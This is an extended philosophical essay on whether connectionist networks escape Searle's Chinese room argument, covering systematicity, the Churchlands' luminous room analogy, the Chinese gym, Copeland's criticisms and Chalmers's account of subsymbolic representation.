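Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They argued that in a classical expression, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the whole expression is, so it can affect what happens next. In a tensor product, they said, the parts are only "imaginary". The vector (1, 2) isn't present anywhere in the six units, so it cannot cause anything.

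The sign-changing example and Chalmers's experiment both count against this. Only the difference that John makes to the numbers has to affect the processing, and that difference is physically present even though John's own vector is not.

Their other reply is harder to answer. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin say the challenge was to explain why minds have to be systematic, not to show that a network could be. Smolensky could wire a network that can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but the same architecture would let him wire one that pairs "John loves Mary" with an unrelated thought.

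Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He argues that the test is whether a network that develops in a normal environment reliably becomes systematic. He concedes that connectionists had no account of development that would show that it does.

The classical explanation has a similar gap. It works because "John" and "Mary" belong to a single category of noun phrases that can go before or after the verb. But a classical system could instead have one list of names for subjects and another for objects, and then it might represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through such a stage. That is a good reason to believe that people are systematic, but systematicity does not follow from having symbols with parts. A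 classical theory also has to explain why people develop the right kind of grammar.

Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that it was generally unclear whether the models of Pollack, Smolensky and Chalmers had met the challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor maintained that Smolensky's solution still did not work, and described its vectors as encoding classical trees. This is a fair description of tensor products, whose roles and fillers come from a symbolic analysis of the sentence. But Smolensky had denied that the processes that use the vectors are classical, and Fodor's description does not settle whether they are.

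### What Searle's man would be shuffling

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a network that can think is a classical program running on unusual hardware. The man in Searle's Chinese room could then ignore the hardware and run the program. He would have a rule book for symbols that stand for John, Mary and love, just as he had one for Schank's restaurant stories, and Searle's argument would apply to the network unchanged.

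If Smolensky is right, the man can still simulate the network, but his slips of paper carry the activities of units, and he multiplies and adds. No rule book about restaurants would describe exactly what he does. Chalmers later argued that this difference in level gives networks a defence against Searle.

Smolensky wrote that a network's internal processes are "just as formal as syntactic symbol manipulations", so Searle's first axiom, that programs are purely formal, covers them too. Smolensky looked for meaning in the network's relation to its surroundings. On his account, a state correctly represents a situation to the extent that it helps the system meet its goals in that situation, for example by making correct predictions. Searle could agree that this kind of representation requires more than syntax.

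Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a machine that responds only to the form of its symbols can still reason sensibly, because a designer can make the symbols' form match their logical relations. From "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", the machine can infer "Mary went to the store". Fodor and Pylyshyn do not derive meaning from syntax either. The inference would be just as valid if "Mary" were the name of a dog, so the structure of the sentence does not determine whom it is about.

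## The luminous room analogy

Axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, applies to the arithmetic of a network as much as to the symbols of a classical program. Churchland and Churchland think nobody knows whether the axiom is true. To show how little the Chinese room supports it, they copy Searle's argument, replace minds with light, and reach a conclusion that physicists reject.

| | Searle's argument | The parallel argument |
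|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are only formal rules for handling symbols. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have thoughts that mean something. | What makes something light is its luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Formal rules alone are not enough for meaning. | Forces alone are not enough for luminance. |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds. | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. |

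Light is electromagnetic, so if the parallel argument is valid, one of its axioms must be false. The Churchlands blame axiom 3. The conclusion depends on reading that axiom as the claim that no forces, however they vary, are enough for light, which is false. The weaker reading, that forces do not *always* produce light, is true, since a magnet on a refrigerator door doesn't glow, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Searle's third axiom can be read in the same two ways.

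The parallel argument does not show that Searle's axiom is false, because a good argument can have the same form as a bad one. The Churchlands are attacking his support for the axiom, so they give the parallel argument a thought experiment too.

### The man with the magnet

The story takes place soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a bar magnet or a charged object up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But it stays pitch-black, and a critic declares it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

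The Churchlands consider three answers that Maxwell could give. He could object that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The critic would say that frequency is beside the point, because the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory requires for light. (Searle likewise says that the speed of the Chinese room is irrelevant.)

Maxwell could instead insist that the room *is* lit, but too feebly for anyone to see. The Churchlands think he would be right but that an audience in the 1860s would have jeered. That leaves him with the more modest answer that axiom 3 is false and begs the question, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that only research can establish whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does. The Churchlands recommend this answer to defenders of classical AI.

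They also list people whose imagination failed them in similar ways. The poets William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, for example, could not conceive of light as small particles. The example is slightly awkward because by 1864 most physicists also denied that light consisted of particles, though for better reasons.

### How dark the room is

The length of a wave is its speed divided by its frequency. Electromagnetic waves travel at about 300,000 km per second, so if the man moves the magnet up and down once a second, each wave is about 300,000 km long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Visible light has wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which gives these frequencies:

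deep red: 3 × 10⁸ ÷ (700 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴ per second

violet: 3 × 10⁸ ÷ (400 × 10⁻⁹) = 7.5 × 10¹⁴ per second

The factor of 10¹⁵ is therefore about right. Speeding up the man's motion by exactly that much would produce radiation just past violet, in the ultraviolet, so the room would still look dark.

The waves are also extremely weak. A charged object gives off more of them than an ordinary magnet does, so suppose the man holds a ball with a charge *q* of 0.1 microcoulombs and moves it a distance *d* of 10 cm either side of the middle. The average power it radiates is

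*P* = μ₀*q*²*d*²ω⁴ ÷ (12π*c*),

where ω is 2π times the frequency, *c* is the speed of light, and μ₀ is a constant that relates electric currents to the magnetic fields they produce. At one cycle per second, this comes to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ watts. The ball would take nearly 700 years to give off as much energy as a single photon of green light. And within about 48,000 km of the ball, the wave is weaker than the part of the electric field that simply follows the ball up and down. To say, as the Churchlands do, that the room is "bathed in luminance" is generous.

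Whether the room counts as lit at all depends partly on what "light" means. *Scientifically Induced Conceptual Change?* notes that scientists use the word for wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, and quotes a textbook that calls such divisions of the spectrum arbitrary. By that usage, the man's waves are not light, though they are the same kind of thing. This hardly matters to Maxwell's theory, because physicists can measure the waves without deciding what to call them, but nobody has a comparable way to measure faint understanding.

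According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker thought the important point was speed. In his view, waving a magnet by hand produces waves too slow for people to see as light, and the man with the rule book computes too slowly for people to think of it as understanding. But frequency is part of Maxwell's theory, and the theory and some facts about the eye together predict that waves of such low frequency will be invisible. Strong AI makes no similar prediction, because the man and a fast computer can run the same program. Its supporters can use speed to explain why people would fail to notice understanding in the room, but not why there would be none.

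The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence, since an animal that is too slow to work out what is happening around it may die. He may be right about intelligence, but Searle's question was about understanding.

### What settled the question about light

Physicists did not settle the question by looking harder into dark rooms. They compared what light does with what electromagnetic waves should do.

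In 1845 Michael Faraday found that a magnet could rotate the polarisation of light passing through glass, which suggested some connection. Maxwell then worked out that electric and magnetic fields should be able to travel together as a wave, at a speed that his equations fix. In modern units, it is

1 ÷ √(μ₀ε₀) = 1 ÷ √(1.257 × 10⁻⁶ × 8.854 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second,

where ε₀ is a constant that relates electric charges to the electric fields they produce. Finding these constants requires only electrical and magnetic measurements, not light. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made an equivalent measurement in 1856, which implied a speed of about 311,000 km per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed light itself at about 315,000 km per second, and Léon Foucault at about 298,000. It would have been a remarkable coincidence if light and electromagnetic waves had nothing to do with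 each other.

In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electric sparks and detected them across the room with a loop of wire. Some were about two-thirds of a metre long, roughly a million times longer than waves of visible light. They bounced off sheets of metal and bent as they passed through a large prism of pitch. A grid of parallel wires blocked them or let them through depending on which way Hertz turned it, which showed that they were polarised.

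Hertz's waves were as invisible as those of the man with the magnet, yet they were excellent evidence for Maxwell's theory because Hertz could detect them without seeing them and compare their properties with the known properties of light.

Testing whether computation can constitute meaning would require something similar. Paul Churchland used the example of light again in his 1994 London Review of Books review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He wrote that the relation between mind and brain will depend on whether neuroscience finds systematic counterparts for all the properties of mental states.

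One of the Churchlands' examples from 1990 suggests what those properties might include. To a coyote, a small mound of fresh dirt means that a gopher is around. If a gardener made the mound, the coyote is mistaken. A theory of meaning would have to explain why the coyote's state is about an absent gopher rather than the fresh dirt in front of it. Deriving what the state is about from a description of the coyote's brain would be a bit like calculating the speed of light from electrical measurements. The Churchlands say that nobody yet knew how the brain manages meaning. Even if a theory of this kind succeeded, supporters of strong AI would still have to show that the same facts follow from a program, whatever hardware runs it.

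The theory of light also left out how brightness looks to an observer. If "luminance" means that look, the third axiom of the parallel argument is true, because waves alone do not produce the look without an observer. The second axiom is then false, because light can exist without anyone seeing it. Physicists could leave the look of brightness to those who study observers, but a theory of the mind has to explain it.

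Searle presses a version of this objection in his book. Churchland answers in the London Review of Books that physics leaves out these experiences only because explaining them also requires a theory of the brain. He says the theory of heat also doesn't cover the effect of temperature on Peru's GNP, yet nobody concludes that Peru's economy is non-physical. William Dowling of Rutgers University replies in a letter that even after physics has fully explained a sunset, his consciousness of it remains to be explained. Churchland could agree, since he thinks neuroscience will explain it. For Searle, this objection about consciousness is also about meaning, because he holds that only states that are conscious, or could become so, really mean anything.

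### Searle's dilemma

Searle replied in *Scientific American* that an argument from analogy is weak unless someone shows that the two cases are alike, and he argued that these two are not. He called the account of light "a causal story right down to the ground". Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, so it made sense to investigate them further. In his view, the only relevant properties of zeros and ones are computational and already well known, so there is no point in waiting for research to reveal hidden powers in them.

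He concludes that the analogy faces a dilemma. If "syntax" means something abstract and mathematical, it has no effects, so it cannot produce understanding in the way that a moving charge produces waves. If it means the physical events in whatever machine runs the program, it does have effects and the analogy works, but any understanding would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI.

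But Searle also grants that symbols, simply as symbols, can do one thing: in a running machine, each step they take part in brings about the next. This does not fit neatly into either half of the dilemma. He treats this power as unimportant, but his opponents think it is what matters. A running program is a physical process in which states cause other states in a definite pattern. The pattern exists only where some states really do cause others, so it is not merely abstract. Other kinds of state could cause one another in the same pattern, so it is not tied to voltages.

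Many of Searle's critics say that strong AI was always about running programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dennett's remark that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, even a simple addition. Programming a machine changes which of its states lead to which others, and Dennett thought this was what could give something a mind, though he thought it unlikely that anything but a brain could run the right program. The philosopher John Haugeland went further and held that serious AI just is a theory about which causal powers a mind requires, as Robert Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*.

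Searle answers that the medium is then doing the causing. In a computer, voltages switch transistors, and in the Chinese room a man moves pieces of paper. This is true, but it does not make the pattern irrelevant. A key opens a lock because of its shape, whether it is brass or steel. The metal does the pushing, but the shape explains why this key works and another doesn't. The material matters too, since a key made of butter would not work, whatever its shape. Searle can likewise say that a mind needs more from its medium than the right pattern. The dilemma neither supports this claim nor rules it out.

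Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, restates Searle's argument so that it covers running programs from the start. He attributes to Searle the view that a machine runs a program if its physical states would follow one another as the program's rules require. On this view, running a program guarantees only that the machine's states are related to one another in certain ways.

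Suppose such a machine is said to be thinking about Vienna. Melnyk compares its states to words. You could learn every rule for combining Russian words without learning what any of them means, or even whether they mean anything. Likewise, he argues, no set of relations between the machine's states guarantees that one of them is about Vienna. He thinks this argument is probably sound if the account of programs is correct. But Searle would need that account to be correct for every kind of program, and he never defends it. Melnyk proposes another account on which the argument fails.

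This is a better argument than the dilemma because it does not treat a running program as having no effects. Its weak point is the comparison with grammar. Russian grammar allows some sentences and forbids others, but it does not make anyone say anything, whereas a running program does make things happen. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters to meaning.

### Recipes and cakes

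Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, makes the point about running programs with a parody of Searle's argument:

- Recipes are purely formal.
- Form alone is not enough to make anything crumbly.
- Cakes are crumbly.
- Therefore, carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

It is a mistake to conclude that if a recipe lacks something, a person who follows it will still lack it afterward. Chalmers says that a program, like a recipe, specifies a class of physical systems, the ones that carry it out, and that these systems have the meaning. Even in the Chinese room, the slips of paper are more than a pile of symbols, because what is on one slip affects what the man writes on others.

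Searle might answer that running programs are formal too, because formal rules determine what they do. Chalmers replies that axiom 3 is then less convincing. A static set of symbols plausibly has no meaning of its own, but it is much less clear that a causal process must lack meaning if it can be specified formally.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, similarly finds Searle's derivation invalid on one reading and its first axiom false on another. The difference could lie in what "programs" means. If it means abstract objects, the conclusion does not cover machines that run them, but if it means running programs, the first axiom is false because they are not purely formal.

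But a recipe specifies ingredients as well as steps, and carrying out the same steps with sand, gravel and glue would not make a cake. A program specifies only the steps, so Searle could accept the parody and add that the result depends on the ingredients. To establish strong AI, Chalmers needs a separate argument that a mind, unlike a cake, depends only on its causal organisation. He has one, based on a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time.

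Maxwell identified light with a particular physical process, not with a pattern that any material could carry. Sound also travels in waves and obeys a similar equation, but it does not light up a room. The history of light is therefore a better analogy for the view that thinking is a certain kind of brain activity than for the view that it is a program.

### A lit room and a dark one

Given what we now know about light, Maxwell's best answer is that the room with the magnet is faintly lit. The matching answer about the Chinese room is that it does understand Chinese, however strange this seems. The Churchlands praise critics who give this answer, but they agree with Searle that the room does not understand. According to MIT's 2015 notes for a course on minds and machines, Maxwell is right despite the derision and strong AI should respond as he did, but the Churchlands also think the Chinese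 room is unlikely to produce any thinking. The notes do not try to reconcile these positions.

The Churchlands can consistently think that Maxwell's theory is true and that classical AI is probably false. If a rival of Maxwell's had thought that light was a vibration of the air, someone could have rung a bell in a dark room, and a critic could have concluded from the continuing darkness that light is not moving air. The critic would have been right, but the room would have looked just as dark as it did when the man waved his magnet. Since the room looks dark whether the theory is true or false, its darkness is not evidence either way.

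By the same reasoning, the Churchlands need a reason other than how the Chinese room seems to deny that it understands. They expect classical AI to fail because its programs were slow and bad at finding relevant knowledge. Searle's room is certainly slow, but by stipulation it finds the knowledge it needs to answer as well as a native speaker. They could say that no classical program would ever manage this, but that would show only that the room could not exist, not that it would lack understanding.

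Damper doubts that thought experiments about minds are as reliable as those in physics, where a well-tested theory lets us calculate what the magnet does. Searle leaves out everything about how his program works, because nobody knew how to write one. Damper thinks Searle's readers have filled in the gaps differently and argued ever since. So the analogy cannot show whether the Chinese room is like the room with the magnet or the room with the bell.

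The analogy does show that someone could be as certain as Searle, for the same sort of reason, and be wrong. Searle therefore cannot know from the Chinese room that axiom 3 is true, though it may be. The philosopher Tim Crane, who discusses the luminous room in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), accepts both points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that Searle begs the question against AI, but that Searle's assumption still seems correct to him.

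## The Chinese gym: parts, wholes and simulations

Searle offers a second thought experiment, the Chinese gym, to anyone who thinks that networks are different from ordinary programs. He imagines a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the units and connections in a network. With the right adjustments, the hall gives correct answers to questions in Chinese. None of the men knows a word of Chinese, and Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either.

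Copeland suggests that the men might do it by passing each other plastic tokens. Green tokens stand for connections that excite a unit, red tokens for connections that inhibit it, and the number of tokens stands for the weight. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to, and during training somebody shouts out changes to the lists.

Five players are enough for the exclusive-or network with an OR unit and an AND unit. When both inputs are on, each input player hands one green token to OR and another to AND. OR and AND then hold two tokens each, which is above both thresholds, so OR gives the output player a green token and AND gives him a red one. These cancel out, and the output correctly stays off. Each player only counts tokens and compares the total with a threshold.

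Others had already imagined crowds working as computers. In Dneprov's Soviet science fiction story *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians pass binary numbers around a stadium for about four hours. The next day a professor tells them that they were acting as a Ural computer and had translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them speaks, although the last word came out as gibberish because a bored student left early. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block has the billion people of China control an artificial body by radio for an hour. He gives each of them one line of a machine's table of rules, such as "if the state is G and light 17 is on, press button 191 and change the state to M", though people often describe them as playing neurons instead. In 1980 Searle had imagined a man opening and closing the valves of a huge set of water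 pipes, in which each connection corresponded to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain.

### The man who memorises the room

The most popular objection to the original Chinese room is the systems reply. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle finds it hard to believe that adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. But his main answer is to imagine that the man memorises the rule book and the symbols, does all the work in his head and walks around outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

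McCarthy liked this version of the story. In his letter to Scientific American, he points out that computers run one program by means of another all the time. For example, an interpreter can run a chess program without containing any rules of chess. McCarthy calls the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process the man is carrying out Man2, and writes that "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't." If people ordinarily ran several mental processes at once, he adds, we might have to say that Searle3 wrote the article, and that Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it and almost stopped him from mailing it.

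The man's head contains two stores of information that don't mix. If somebody tells him in English that a certain restaurant has burned down, his Chinese answers may still include recommendations to eat there. If somebody tells him in Chinese, the Chinese answers will change, but he won't be able to say in English what happened to the restaurant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by the philosopher David Cole. If people ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what he had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's. If the program can also answer in Korean, the Korean speaker might have different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole takes this to suggest that any mind that understood Chinese would be distinct from Searle's. That seems right, but it doesn't show that such a mind exists, because a character in a novel can also differ from the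 author in these ways without having a mind.

Searle had already considered in 1980 the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the *man* knows when he applies the rules, and McCarthy claims that the process knows more than the man does.

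Searle also complained that the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the man can pass the Turing test. By that standard, he said, we would have to say that his stomach understands too, since we can describe it as processing information. The comparison is weak because a stomach can't hold a conversation. His complaint about evidence is better. McCarthy says in his letter that Man2 knows Chinese but gives little reason to believe it, and Damper reports that Harnad dismissed such second minds as ad hoc speculation. Still, Searle claims to have *refuted* strong AI, so he needs to rule Man2 out, and his critics only need to point out that he hasn't done so.

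Damper also questions whether anybody knows what it would be like to have memorised such a program. He learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that Searle's man, unlike a child at school, has no teacher and doesn't know what the exercise is for.

### Neurons and headcounts

Churchland and Churchland make two replies to the gym. One is that it doesn't matter whether any player understands Chinese, because no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

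A character in Dneprov's story makes the same point. Anton Golovin, a cybernetics enthusiast, objects that each mathematician was acting as a single switch or neuron, whereas a thought is produced by many neurons together. The professor answers that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people producing them. Golovin gives up too easily, since our neurons don't know what we are thinking either. In another thought experiment, Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. He argues that these neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they were producing somebody who understands English.

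The small exclusive-or game also shows a group doing something that none of its members does. Five players acting as threshold units can together compute exclusive or, which no single threshold unit can. Searle can accept this because he distinguishes computing from understanding. But he then needs a further reason to infer that the gym doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that none of the players does.

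The Churchlands' other reply is that the gym is far too small. They assume one person for each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" for each connection. With 10¹¹ neurons and an average of 10³ connections each, this comes to at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of over 10,000 earths. More recent estimates change the sum as follows:

| | 1990 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | 10¹¹ | about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
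| Connections | 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| People on earth | about 5.3 billion | about 8.3 billion |
| Earths needed | about 19,000 | about 12,000 to 120,000 |

The children account for nearly all of these people. In Copeland's version, the players deliver their own tokens, so 86 billion players would be enough, about the population of ten earths. Each would have a list of 1,000 to 12,000 names. At one delivery per second, a player with 1,200 names would take 20 minutes to pass on a single signal.

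If each person played ten neurons in turn, the population of one earth would almost be enough. Giving each person more neurons would reduce the number of people needed, until a single man did everything, very slowly, and the gym became the Chinese room. The number of people therefore affects how long the computation takes but not what it computes, so Searle can reasonably say that the number is irrelevant to his argument.

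The size of the network affects how far we should trust the picture of a gym. NETtalk would fit in one, since it needs only 309 players, one for each unit, but nobody thinks that NETtalk understood English. Readers who picture a few hundred men handing tokens around and feel sure that the gym doesn't understand Chinese may be right about that gym, but a network that small couldn't hold a conversation.

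Block's billion citizens are also too few, because each handles one line of his table, and the table needs a line for every combination of state and input. The Churchlands say that the retina sends the brain almost a million separate signals at once. Even if each were simply on or off, a million signals would allow 2^1,000,000 inputs, a number with about 300,000 digits. A cleverer division of labour would need fewer people, but the citizens would then no longer have one line each.

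The Churchlands say that if somebody built the gym on the right scale and copied all the pathways faithfully, we might have "a large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain". They think we should assume by default that it would think, though they aren't certain, because their theory of how brains work might be mistaken.

### Copeland's two faulty steps

In 1993, Copeland criticized Searle's arguments step by step, beginning with the original Chinese room. Searle argues that because no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man in the room to understand Chinese, it doesn't enable the system to understand Chinese either. Copeland objects that this doesn't follow, just as the fact that a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea doesn't show that the company hasn't.

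Copeland claims only that Searle's argument fails to prove that the room doesn't understand Chinese. He himself thinks that a system running Schank's story program would not understand anything. Damper doubts that this position really differs from the systems reply, which one can read as saying that the system *could* understand. He also objects to a later version of the example, saying that a company can own things only because the law treats it rather like a person. But an argument form is invalid if even one example has true premises and a false conclusion, regardless of why the example works.

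Searle's story about memorising the rule book repairs the argument by adding two premises:

- The system is part of the man.
- If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.

The argument is now valid, but Copeland thinks the second of these premises is false. He imagines that fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small patch of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The researchers type in formulas, the patch proves them, and the proofs appear on a screen. The man watches without understanding any of it, and he can't prove the theorems even though part of him can.

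If Searle insisted that the man can now prove theorems without realising it, he would have to dismiss the man's sincere denial. Yet Searle relies on the same sort of denial when the man with the memorised rule book says that he doesn't understand Chinese.

Damper considers the kidnapping too far-fetched to show anything. Copeland gives a more ordinary example in a later paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. He says that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves.

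A better reply for Searle would be that these parts of the brain only produce the right results. A pocket calculator does this too, and Searle doesn't think it understands arithmetic. Perhaps a part of a person can catch balls or prove theorems when the person can't, but cannot *understand* anything the person doesn't. Copeland rejects this restriction as well. He thinks that if someone could get the victim's liver to work like a brain, with its own input and output, the liver could have any mental ability the victim lacked.

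One can make the same point using only a living brain, which Searle agrees can understand. Suppose surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's brain alive inside an English speaker's abdomen and connect it to its own keyboard. The brain should still understand Chinese, and its host still wouldn't. Searle might say that the brain is inside the host's body but isn't really part of the host. McCarthy could then say that Man2 isn't really part of Man1, even though both are in the same head.

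Copeland finds two inferences in the argument about the gym:

1. No player understands Chinese, so the gym as a whole doesn't.
2. The gym doesn't understand Chinese, so the network that it simulates doesn't.

Concluding that the gym doesn't understand Chinese because no player does repeats the earlier mistake. The mistake is more obvious here because no player has the whole system inside him. One man could memorise all the lists, but that would turn the gym back into the Chinese room.

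Searle's inference from the gym to the network conflicts with his own frequent warning not to confuse a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza. If a simulation can lack what the original has, then the fact that it lacks something is no evidence that the original lacks it too. Copeland points out that "the original can do it, so the simulation can" and "the simulation can't do it, so the original can't" are logically equivalent, so Searle can't reject the first and use the second.

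The original Chinese room avoids this difficulty because the man with the rule book actually is a symbol manipulator, not a simulation of one. A network works by units exciting and inhibiting one another, so a crowd with tokens and lists only simulates it.

Copeland allows one exception. If thinking is a kind of computation, a sufficiently exact simulation of that computation is the same computation, so it would have to think if the original did. But he doesn't believe that people with pockets full of tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. Searle could stipulate that they can, since this is a thought experiment, but Copeland answers that he has no firm intuitions about a world so different from ours.

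### What Searle can still say

Searle can avoid the objection about simulations by claiming less about the network. He only needs the gym, like the man in the room, to perform the right computation without understanding Chinese. One such system would refute strong AI even if the network, or a brain, understood Chinese for some other reason. This is close to what he wrote in *Scientific American*, where he denies that parallel systems understand Chinese "solely by virtue of doing the computations". The argument requires the gym to perform the same computation as the network, which is possible in principle if the numbers in the network have finitely many digits.

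Searle would still need to show that the gym doesn't understand Chinese, but he agrees with the Churchlands that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity. "That is, of course, a possibility, but it has nothing to do with computation," he writes. He reasons that a serial machine can compute anything that a parallel one can, and the man in the Chinese room does the computing without understanding. So the gym provides no independent evidence against strong AI, because it relies on the Chinese room argument, including the step from the man not understanding Chinese to the whole system not understanding it.

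It is also hard to see what the understanding would depend on, if not computation. The players form a system only because of who gives tokens to whom. Searle could say that the physical process of exchanging tokens has some special power, but he would have to explain why the same exchanges between machines might lack it.

That leaves the feeling that a crowd of people couldn't have a mind of its own. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar feeling in the early 18th century. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said that someone walking around inside would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that a brain enlarged in this way would look no more promising. So the feeling is wrong about brains, the one kind of thing we know can think, and is weak evidence about anything else.

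Block sees this problem and admits that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more suitable for conscious experience than a group of little men. We disregard our doubts about brains because we know we have brains and are conscious. He thinks we have better reasons to keep our doubts about the nation of China. It is designed to mimic us, so its screams are not good evidence of pain, and it doesn't work like us inside.

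The point about mimicry applies to the gym too, since its builders set out to produce fluent answers. The point about its insides is weaker, because a gym that copied a brain neuron by neuron would be much more like us than Block's citizens with their table of rules. Block was also writing mainly about conscious experience. But he was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle when the question was whether the Chinese room understood Chinese.

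Block didn't think slowness was a good reason for doubt. We might meet intelligent beings who move so slowly that we can follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography. He also didn't object to a system having people as parts. In another of his stories, tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons, protons and other particles, and together make up what seem to be ordinary chemical elements. After a few years of breathing air and eating food made of this matter, a colonist would consist mostly of spaceships. Block believes, and Searle could agree, that the colonist would still think and feel pain, since the electrochemical processes in the synapses would be the same as before.

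## Whether distributed processing escapes the Chinese room

Searle's Chinese gym depends on his original Chinese room argument, so his case against networks is only as good as that argument is when applied to them. Churchland and Churchland claim that the argument doesn't apply to networks. The networks they describe transform vectors, and handling symbols by rules that respond to their structure is just one skill that such a network "may or may not learn to display". They say Searle's argument is about machines that work by such rules, so it wouldn't threaten networks even if it were sound.

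Searle admits that he designed the Chinese room with traditional AI in mind, but argues that it applies to "any computational system". A serial machine can compute anything a parallel one can, and so can the man in the room.

When the man simulates a network, a typical rule might be to multiply the number in drawer 12 by 0.37 and add the result to the number in drawer 40. None of these rules depends on the structure of a Chinese sentence, so the Churchlands have described networks correctly. But he needs no Chinese to follow the rules, and he wouldn't learn any by following them.

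Whether the argument covers him depends on what "formal" means in axiom 1. If it describes only rules for rearranging symbols by their shape and order, the network's arithmetic isn't formal and the Churchlands are right. If a procedure is formal whenever one can state it without mentioning meaning and carry it out in any material, the arithmetic is as formal as anything in LISP. Searle used the wider sense in 1990, so this escape works only against a narrower argument than the one he had printed a few pages earlier. (The word "symbol" stretches in the same way. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) counts ordinary feedforward networks as symbol systems, by treating each unit as a symbol that need not stand for anything.)

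### Two meanings of "symbol"

Chalmers thought that networks might escape the Chinese room argument, but in his 1992 paper on it he dismissed as too simple the reply that the argument doesn't apply to them. Almost all networks run as programs, so an argument about programs applies to them directly. He blamed the confusion on two meanings of "symbol". All computers manipulate symbols in the loose sense of computational tokens, but only the programs of classical AI manipulate tokens meant to represent things.

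He thought that the same confusion gave Searle's argument much of its appeal. The argument is that computers can't understand because they only manipulate symbols, which are meaningless. This confuses the tokens that a computer manipulates with the representations that would need to have meaning. They are the same items in a classical program, but in a distributed network the representations are patterns over many units. Nobody supposed that a single unit's activity meant anything, so its lack of meaning doesn't weaken the connectionist's position. Searle would have to show separately that the patterns are meaningless.

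Chalmers's defence doesn't depend on parallel hardware. By his definition, a network with one unit for each concept is symbolic, and a serial computer that simulates a distributed network is subsymbolic. Searle's remark that serial machines can do whatever parallel ones can is a good answer to anyone who relies on parallelism, but it doesn't affect Chalmers's argument.

### Exchanging an elephant and a dog

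Chalmers still has to explain why a pattern is a better candidate for meaning than a token. He points out that the token ELEPHANT in a LISP program is arbitrary. A computer might store it as eight bits, but it always moves those bits together, and any other eight would do as well. If a programmer swapped ELEPHANT and DOG throughout a program and its data, only the words it printed would change.

By contrast, he says, exchanging two patterns in a network would stop it from working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would interfere with all its other representations. A tiny network shows how this can happen. Two units represent four things, and an output unit should turn on for the large ones:

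| | Pattern | Pattern after exchange | Output for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | On |
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Off |
| Oak tree | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | On |
| Apple | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |

Before the exchange, the output unit needs only a weight of 1 from the second unit and a threshold of 0.5. After it, the output must be on for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but off for (1, 1) and (0, 0). This is exclusive or, which no single threshold unit can compute, whatever its weights, so one would have to add a hidden layer.

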